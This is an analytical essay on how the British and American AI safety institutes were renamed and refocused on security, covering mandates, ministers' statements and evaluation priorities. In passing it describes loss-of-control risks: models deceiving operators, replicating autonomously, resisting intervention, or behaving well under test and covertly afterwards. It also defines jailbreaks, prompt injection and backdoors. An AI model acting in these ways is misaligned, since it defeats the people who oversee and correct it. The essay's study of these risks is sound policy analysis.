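# From AI safety institutes to AI security institutes: what changed in their mandates and why it matters

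## What the AI safety institutes were set up to do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and studies the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Japan founded a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government offices with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026.

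### Frontier models and evaluations

The institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at the summit agreed on a definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, and narrower systems that could cause harm. The definition is relative, and models that were at the frontier in 2023 have since fallen well behind. Testers therefore have to keep obtaining new models from the companies that build them.

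An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a model from giving harmful help. Scoring can be simple. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), from the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), reports whether models complied with harmful requests, answered questions correctly, and completed tasks such as coding challenges. The institute used another language model for some of the grading and, where necessary, compared that model's marks with those of human graders on a sample of the answers.

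techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, described the main techniques. In red teaming, experts try to break a model's safeguards. Human uplift evaluations measure how far a model would help someone who wants to do harm. The aim, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, is to estimate the model's counterfactual impact, meaning what a bad actor could do with it beyond what he could already do without it. Agent evaluations cover systems that make longer-term plans, use tools such as web browsers and act with little supervision.

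All these techniques examine the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* pointed out in May 2024 that the safety institutes were testing models such as GPT-4 or Gemini, not the products other firms build on them.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, argued that governments should not rely on AI developers "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, which had incentives to build the best models fastest, and that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

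Of the two reasons, only national security is an argument for putting the tester inside the state. A university or an auditing firm could in principle have dealt with the problem of companies marking their own homework, given access and money. But judging whether a model gives real help with a chemical weapon requires very sensitive knowledge, because the testers must know which details matter. National security was part of the British case for an institute more than a year before "security" entered the institute's name.

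Sunak also explained why he would not legislate yet. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand, and offered a testing body as the way to gain that understanding. At the close of the summit, he said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

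The summit produced two agreements. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about risk. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, reached a narrower agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) also lists the companies that took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks", and acknowledged that the models should be tested both before and after deployment. Governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, as far as they safely could.

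In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging frontier models. But the agreement uses noncommittal verbs (governments "plan" and participants "recognise"), and nothing in it obliges a company to hand over a model.

### The British mandate

The British government launched its institute in November 2023, on the last day of the summit, and presented the mandate to Parliament in a command paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (CP 960, 2023). The institute grew out of an existing team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers had announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, became chair of the institute. The taskforce had begun with £100 million, and the government committed to continuing its 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest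 of the decade, provided the need remained.

The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". That wording is broad enough to cover surprises from attackers, accidents or slow changes in society. The government gave the institute three functions to pursue this mission.

1. Develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems.
2. Carry out foundational research on AI safety. The examples included tools for finding bias in training data and work on a known weakness of testing, the tendency of evaluators to underestimate what a system can do.
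3. Help governments, companies, academics and the public to exchange information, on a voluntary basis. Competition law and trade secrets limit what firms can tell one another, and the government thought the institute could act as a trusted intermediary.

For the evaluations, the government named four areas that early work would probably cover:

- Dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that attackers can turn to their own purposes. The paper mentions cybercrime, biological and chemical science, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and the acquisition of weapons. The concern here is misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or state to cause harm.
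- Societal impacts. The government listed psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, "biased outputs and reasoning", effects on democracy and on trust in institutions, and "systemic discrimination". It expected to do part of this work after release, from usage data and reports of incidents.
- System safety and security. Evaluators would attack complete systems and examine individual safeguards, to find out where the protections fail. They would also consider insecure model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.
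- Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Evaluators would look for abilities that could lead to it, such as deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene.

In 2023 the government put misuse and the breaking of safeguards, which involve an attacker, on the same list as biased answers and systems that escape their operators' control, which don't need one. Its press notice for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, covered the same range, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

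The UK government also said the institute would not be a regulator or determine regulation. The institute would not declare any system "safe", and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The government said evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and hoped they would serve as an early warning system. It conceded that an evaluation may fail to find the limits of a system's abilities and cannot guarantee that the system's safeguards work. This was part of the reason for not certifying systems as safe, since an official certificate would have claimed more than the tests could support.

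In CP 960, the government also wrote that states have a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems", and it undertook to share findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. The paper's glossary does not define public accountability. The government did not specify what the institute must publish or when, which left much of what "appropriately" meant to later judgment.

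The programme soon narrowed in practice. In February, Hogarth (2024) announced in the institute's *third progress report* that the institute had begun testing unreleased models, with 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. His testing plan kept four headings close to those of CP 960, but the misuse heading now focused on chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence, and no longer included persuasion and disinformation. Under societal impacts, he mentioned how interacting with AI systems affects people and what tasks they use them for, but not bias or discrimination.

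The first published results showed the same shift in emphasis. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, listed the areas of its April tests as cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. This does not show that the institute had dropped the subject, since it had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead that work, and a first technical report need not cover everything. But by September 2024, the institute's own summary of its work, which Araujo and colleagues quote, placed misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards under evaluations and "societal resilience" under research. Comparing the later mandate with the 2023 text alone misses this earlier shift.

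### The American mandate

According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), the American institute's purpose was to support duties that President Joe Biden had given the Department of Commerce in an executive order of October 2023. The department placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement science and technical standards. The order's title included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to describe the development and use of AI, so the American founding texts, too, mentioned safety and security together.

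The institute described its mandate more fully in the strategic vision it published in May 2024. NIST summarised the institute's philosophy in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The institute's goals included advancing that science and spreading good practice. It planned to test advanced models before deployment for "potential and emerging risks", to run other tests that would document the range of existing risks, and to research synthetic content detection, model security and technical safeguards. It also wanted practical solutions to "both near and long-term AI safety challenges", a phrase broad enough to include harm without an attacker.

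The American institute nevertheless addressed misuse early. In July 2024 it issued draft guidance on managing misuse risk in dual-use foundation models, which are large general models with both peaceful and harmful uses. The draft covered threat profiles, how developers should set thresholds of acceptable risk, and measures against model theft. Such guidance was a larger part of the American institute's role than of the British institute's, as expected given that the American institute was part of a standards agency.

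It was also much smaller. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen, compared with about £100 million and dozens of researchers for the British institute. When they wrote in October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

### Access by consent

Neither institute could compel a company to submit a model, and the British one relied on promises. Hogarth counted nine companies that had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models before and after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute says Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving the British institute pre-release access.

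NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (29 August 2024) describes separate memoranda of understanding between the American institute and two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each memorandum established a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST referred only to "a range of risk areas", whereas CP 960 had listed specific subjects for testing.

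These voluntary arrangements led to actual testing in 2024, at least of models from companies that chose to give access. UK AISI wrote in a blog post on model evaluations that since November 2023 it had reported results for four large language models and conducted several pre-deployment tests. It also lists joint pre-deployment evaluations with the American institute, including one of OpenAI's o1 model and one of an Anthropic model.

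People already disagreed about whether the institutes should have had stronger powers. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company that refused risked stricter enforcement later. They also think that having no regulatory duties kept the institutes small and quick and helped them work with industry. But they report a concern that officials who depend on a company's goodwill may be too lenient with it, and that a working voluntary system may reduce support for legislation. They also see a case for combining expertise and regulatory power in a single agency, since rules might then be technically sounder. The published record from 2024 doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows that cooperative companies gave testers access to their models but contains no case in which an institute wanted to stop a release and the company went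 ahead anyway.

### Safety and security

CP 960 put security within the institute's remit before the later change of name: "Both AI safety and security are in scope." Safety and security are easier to separate outside AI than within it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) compares them to two ways of protecting a building. Sound structure and good wiring protect the people inside from collapse and fire, while locks and guards keep burglars out, so a secure building can still be unsafe if its wiring is faulty.

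Their examples from AI include the self-driving car. It is a safety failure if a sudden downpour confuses the car's perception and it crashes, and a security failure if hackers send it false GPS signals or disable its brakes remotely. The difference is whether someone intended the harm, and it affects the choice of tools. To detect accidental corruption, engineers can attach a checksum to a message, which is a short value computed from the content. An adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

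Some cases involve failures of both safety and security. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse requests for malicious code, and an attacker finds a wording that gets past the refusal. This is a security failure because someone has deliberately defeated a defence. It is also a safety failure because the chatbot has produced something that can harm other people, which the defence was meant to prevent. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) concludes from how the two interact that security is often a precondition of safety.

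Writers also disagree about where the boundary between AI safety and AI security lies. In CP 960 the government defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It used "AI security" much more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them or leak information about them. This boundary depends on whether people or the AI system need protection, and Qi and colleagues draw a similar one. Lin and colleagues draw theirs by intent, so they count preventing the deliberate use of a chatbot for disinformation or malicious code as security work. Officials have since used "AI security" more broadly than CP 960 did, to mean protecting people, states and systems against hostile use of AI as well as attacks on it, and some also include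 loss of control.

A test of whether a model would help a novice make a chemical weapon is a safety test under the 2023 definitions, because the possible victims are people and nobody is attacking the model. The same test, with the same questions, becomes a security test if the definition is based on intent. Tests for biased answers and loss of control are harder to reclassify because they involve no hostile actor, though officials could stretch the meaning of security to include loss of control.

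## The British renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government published a press release the same day. Ten days later Kyle made a written statement to Parliament and sent a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. Readers have to piece together the revised mandate from these four short texts, which do not fully agree.

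The press release and the written statement differ first on whether the focus on security was new. The UK government wrote in the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". But Kyle (2025) told Parliament in the written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that they would "continue to be a driving principle", and that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The press release itself contains both positions, since Kyle spoke there of "the changes I'm announcing today" and promised in his next paragraph that the institute's work "won't change".

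### What Kyle added

Kyle set up a criminal misuse team inside the institute to do research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year, and the government was already planning to outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised to produce it. The press release also named fraud as a subject. Kyle gave the example of attackers who used live deepfakes to pass as bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million.

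The government's 2023 list of dual-use capabilities included cybercrime but neither of these offences. They are also an odd fit for an institute that studies frontier models, because an image generator adapted for abuse is a specialised tool and may be far from the frontier. The renaming therefore came with a wider remit in one respect, although most of the commentary at the time described a narrower one.

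Kyle also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence. Together they would assess how far the scientific abilities of frontier models could serve harmful as well as peaceful purposes. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said this work was already under way and named two other partners, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence. That goes further than Kyle, who spoke of assessing what the models can do and did not propose any military use for them.

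Kyle also told the institute to play a leading part in testing open and closed models from any country. The institute can download and test open models without permission because their developers have published the weights. But the instruction gave it no new access to closed models from foreign companies that had made no commitments to Britain. Kyle did not say which countries he had in mind, though earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof of how suddenly AI can advance. The institute would share the results with allies but not with the public.

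### What he excluded

The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's press release. In Munich, Kyle said that the staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In the written statement, he said only that their work "doesn't centre on" such questions. Most of this wording does not rule out work on these subjects, since a team can do some work on a subject without focusing on it. Kyle said that other programmes in his department dealt with bias.

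Bias had been part of the mandate since 2023, although Hogarth had left it out of his testing plan by February 2024. Meyer (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had still invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport and emergency services use it. Kyle's claim that the team had "always" concentrated on security is therefore more accurate about its testing than about the research it offered to fund.

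Excluding freedom of speech was stranger, because the government had not put it on the 2023 list of subjects for evaluation. The closest entries were disinformation and manipulation.

Some observers thought Kyle had excluded more than these two subjects. Meyer wrote that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks", and other critics assumed he had dropped disinformation too. But Kyle did not mention privacy or the psychological effects of AI in any of the four texts. He did promise protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which could well include a foreign disinformation campaign. After February 2025, outsiders knew that bias was no longer a priority but could not tell whether most of the other societal harms on the 2023 list still were.

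Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

### What he kept

Meyer also reported that the institute no longer appeared to be concentrating on the possibility of "AI running amok", but Kyle's speech contradicts this. Meyer's inference was reasonable from the press release, which did not mention loss of control. In the speech, Kyle said the institute's scientists were studying, among other things, "how AI could undermine human control". He cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that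 risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said that losing oversight and control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

In the letter, Kyle repeated the warning about the models themselves but left out the word "catastrophic". He introduced the warning by saying that ministers must attend to the security risks of tomorrow as well as those of today, so he was using "security" in the broad sense that includes threats without a human attacker. The subject remained in official descriptions of the institute's work. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, included "risks from autonomous systems" in her account of it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a copy of a written parliamentary answer. Naming a risk does not show how many people are working on it, and the February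 texts give no figures for staff or money by subject.

Kyle also did not change the institute's legal position, and it still had no power over releases. He said in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and "not a blocker to innovation".

### The reasons he gave

Kyle argued that the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", but he cited no survey to support this in the speech or the letter.

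He then distinguished science from politics, saying that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". The reasoning is that people disagree about what counts as bias because of their values as much as the facts, and that civil servants with scientific training have no authority to settle such disagreements for everyone else. This is a reasonable argument against having the institute rule on bias, but a much weaker one against having it measure bias. Researchers can measure how often a model gives different answers about two groups of people and leave ministers to decide whether the difference is acceptable. The institute already handled dangerous capabilities this way.

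Kyle also presented security as a condition of economic growth. In January 2025 the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. Kyle said that none of the plan's benefits were possible unless Britain could reduce the risks, because "businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them". By his reasoning, an institute that finds dangers early and helps companies fix them makes it easier for firms and public services to buy AI. In a statement to the news site Axios, he called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress".

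This is a good argument for having a testing institute, but it doesn't favour security over other subjects. People may also distrust a system because it treats them unfairly. Birtwistle made this point when he cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn public opinion against the technology. The argument also doesn't depend on the word "security". In January 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Clement-Jones, complained that Britain had "inexplicably renamed" the institute, "muddling two distinct concepts". Lord Leong, answering for the government, did not defend the name. He made Kyle's case for growth using the word "safety" instead, saying that ministers were pursuing "AI safety with such determination, because it is what unlocks opportunity" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

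Kyle's best evidence came from the institute's own tests. He reported "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. In 2024, models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. Every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and Kyle thought it almost certain that capabilities would keep improving. If dangerous capabilities are growing and every tested model's safeguards are vulnerable, a government has good reason to put more testers on misuse, whatever its foreign policy. The findings explain the exclusion of bias less well. The institute had already dropped bias from its testing plan, so publicly ruling it out is unlikely to have freed many people for other work.

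### The Paris summit and Washington

Many commentators linked the renaming to US politics. Meyer wrote that the new mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Donald Trump. The day before the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described Britain as reshaping its policy "to better align with the US".

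They had reason to make the connection. Trump had returned to office in January and quickly rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 11 February, three days before Kyle spoke in Munich, Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He told the delegates that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, which he called the title of an earlier conference, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, summarises his priorities as making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and making its growth good for workers.

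The summit closed with a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Sixty-one countries signed it, including France, China, India and Japan, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain refused. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the signatories promised to widen access to AI and to make its development transparent, safe, secure and trustworthy. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Birtwistle found it difficult to pinpoint which parts of the declaration the government disagreed with.

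Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans when it declined to sign the summit declaration. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US". Baroness Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated the official reasons in a letter five months later and added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Both statements concern the declaration and do not explain why Kyle renamed the institute.

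The refusal can also be read as having little to do with deference. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, considered it alongside Britain's continued spending on AISI and suggested that Britain may have been willing to "defend the Bletchley legacy". The official complaint fits this reading. Britain objected that the declaration contained too little about security risks, whereas Vance worried in Paris that governments were too averse to risk, so the two countries may have had different reasons for not signing. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, nevertheless welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work closely with American partners.

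The closest thing to testimony about motive concerns the delay of a different measure, a promised bill that would turn the companies' voluntary commitments on testing into legal duties and was late by early 2025. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, reported that Onwurah's committee had asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to criticism of Europe from Vance and Elon Musk. Anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. A government spokesperson replied that the government still aimed to legislate. If the sources were right, ministers were adjusting AI policy to suit Washington in the same month that they renamed the institute. That would make the critics' explanation of the new name more believable, though the sources were talking about the bill rather than the renaming.

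The three-day gap between Vance's speech and Kyle's, which made the story attractive to reporters, is weak evidence that Vance's speech prompted the renaming. Kyle certainly knew what Vance had said by the time he spoke in Munich, but three days is very little time to arrange a joint team with the Home Office, work with a defence laboratory and an agreement with a company, so officials had probably prepared most of the package before Vance spoke. Ministers may still have been following Washington, since they could see where the new administration was heading well before the summit.

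The wording is better evidence. Fox News reported that Vance, in Paris, had called for American AI to stay free of "ideological bias" and had promised never to restrict the right to free speech. Kyle ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, although freedom of speech had not been on the institute's list. He seems to have been responding to a suspicion that AI safety bodies would end up policing opinion. The American administration was the most powerful body to hold that suspicion at the time, though Kyle may also have had critics at home in mind.

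But the institute had begun to concentrate on misuse and autonomous systems in early 2024, when Biden was president and his government was building its own safety institute, so that shift could not have been an attempt to follow Trump. Kyle also told an international audience in the same week that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, which he would be unlikely to say if he wanted only to please Vance. The desire for good relations with Washington probably influenced how he presented the institute more than what he asked it to test, though internal papers could show otherwise.

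### The Anthropic agreement

Other critics thought the government was courting industry. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords that ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting their language from "safety" to "growth". The minister who replied promised safeguards in a planned scheme to relax rules on AI but did not address the remark about the name (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

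The government had invited this suspicion by announcing the new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the agreement on 13 February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans to explore how AI could improve citizens' access to public services and information. The two sides also planned to look at scientific research, support for start-ups, the supply chain for advanced AI, and the use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models across the economy. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves later procurement decisions open. Meyer noted that neither side mentioned any money.

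In one clause, the department and Anthropic agreed to continue their joint research, through AISI, on the "capabilities and security risks" of AI systems. The document therefore covers both the government's hopes of using Anthropic's products and its arrangements for examining them.

Nothing in the memorandum suggests that Anthropic asked for a narrower mandate or gained one in exchange for its help. The company had given the institute access to its models before the renaming, and Amodei promised in the press release to keep working with it. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-innovation Washington think tank ITIF, wanted faster adoption of AI but called the announcement a missed opportunity in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025). It wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology.

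The relationship that followed is the more serious concern. The department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and the company described this as building on the memorandum. By January 2026 the government also had memoranda with OpenAI and Cohere, another developer. The department that runs the institute therefore has a conflict of interest, whatever the institute is called. It has its own reasons to stay on good terms with companies whose models the institute tests, and it needs their consent to test those models before release.

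## The American renamings of 2025 and 2026

The American changes ran from January 2025 to October 2026 and never added "security" to the name. The Trump administration instead made its shift to security through the centre's tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed six of them in June 2025, and NIST still publishes the list in almost the same words.

### From the revoked order to the new name

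In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the institute's original purpose, and signed his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House later called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The institute continued to exist after the revocation because it was a unit of NIST, so its future was up to the Secretary of Commerce.

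In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's research partners. Removing "AI fairness" probably mattered most in practice, because fairness is a subject of research and the removal signals that NIST no longer wants that work. "AI safety" is more of a general label, so a researcher could still test whether a model helps with biological weapons without using the phrase.

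The institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration planned to adopt that name within days. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Axios added that the institute had narrowly avoided large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Less than a week later, Lutnick announced a different name. Either someone removed "safety" very late or the sources had seen an outdated draft, but in both cases at least some officials had been willing to keep the word.

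### What Lutnick announced

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Its headline calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The text uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name and does not mention bias, privacy or loss of control.

He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while ensuring that the systems "remain secure to our national security standards". The department also gave a less combative reason, saying the change would let it use its scientific and industrial expertise to understand what fast-developing systems can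 do and to find vulnerabilities and threats in systems from the United States and abroad.

In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick wanted both to hold companies to national security standards and to free them from such standards. The two promises are consistent if "these standards" means the previous administration's rules, which Lutnick considered a pretext, and "our" standards means new ones limited to real threats. But Lutnick gave no example of the censorship he had in mind. The institute itself had no power to censor or regulate anyone, so his complaint makes more sense as a criticism of Biden's AI policy in general.

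Lutnick also made the centre "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. This wording presents the centre partly as a service to companies. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* predicted that the centre would keep writing guidance and running tests, but in support of the administration's light-touch approach to regulation.

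### Guidelines and evaluations

The centre's first listed task is to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving "the security of AI systems", and to help industry write voluntary standards. The Biden-era institute also wrote guidance, but its July 2024 draft was about misuse, whereas the new wording refers more naturally to attacks on the system itself.

The difference is smaller in practice than on paper. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, gave examples of what the agency meant by AI security. Staff would study prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past a model's refusals. They would also study whether anyone can detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A jailbreak test measures how well safeguards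 hold against people who want harmful help, so some of the earlier work on misuse fits under the new heading.

The wording narrowed most for the second task, testing models. In its 2024 strategic vision, the institute planned to test for "potential and emerging risks" and to work on near-term and long-term safety challenges. Lutnick told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may pose national security risks, and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

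He did not define "demonstrable". The sensible reading is that an evaluator must be able to show, with evidence, that an existing model has a dangerous capability. It can hardly mean that the harm must already have happened, because the centre would then have to wait for a chemical attack before testing models for that risk.

A test that Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, developed with the centre illustrates this reading. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Roughly 30 frontier models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. The results demonstrate knowledge and a weakness in the safeguards, but not that a novice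 could make a weapon, since producing a working substance takes more than a correct answer on a test. A "demonstrable" risk in this field is therefore partly an inference, and officials must decide how much they will accept.

The condition is hardest to apply to loss of control. An evaluator who observed a model deceiving its operators or copying itself to another computer would have demonstrated a risk, and the words "such as" leave room for subjects beyond the three that Lutnick named. Work on abilities that no model yet has is much harder to fit in, although it had an obvious place in the institute's 2024 wording.

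Bias fails for the opposite reason, because researchers can demonstrate it easily but unfair treatment of a job applicant is not a threat to national security. Requiring both conditions excludes more risks than either would alone. There is a practical case for this, since a small office has to choose which risks to study, and evidence from tests is a better guide than speculation. But the centre may then start looking for a danger only after a model has shown it.

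The word "unclassified" also limits the centre. Its staff can design tests with companies and academics who have no security clearance, and can discuss the results with the developers who need to fix the problems, but they must leave out secret knowledge that would make some tests more realistic, such as how a particular weapon works. Other parts of government can run tests that use such knowledge. In May 2026, Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) cited American media reports that the National Security Agency had obtained and was testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Trump's executive order of June 2026 provided for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to a machine-generated summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy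 documents.

An unclassified evaluation can still be kept from the public, however. Lutnick did not promise to publish any, and the results can contain a company's trade secrets or details that officials prefer not to release.

### Rival systems and foreign rules

The third task Lutnick gave the centre does not appear among the 2024 goals. The centre is to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Evaluators therefore have to find out whether a rival is catching up and whether other countries are buying its products. Their findings may be useful to the White House even if the rival's models pose no unusual danger. The centre has since assessed several Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

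The fourth task also concerns adversaries' systems, which evaluators are to search for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior". This requires methods for finding behaviour that a model does not reveal in ordinary use. Researchers who worry about loss of control want the same methods, because they fear that a model might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. But Lutnick assigned this search only for foreign systems. If a flaw in training made an American model behave covertly, the centre would have to examine it under the second task, as a demonstrable risk to national security.

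Under the fifth task, the centre coordinates with other parts of government to develop and run evaluations. Lutnick named the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but no agency responsible for health, employment, consumer protection or civil rights. Testers of weapons-related capabilities need the partners he named, because those agencies employ the people who understand the weapons. The list is only illustrative, but the examples match the narrower subject of the tests.

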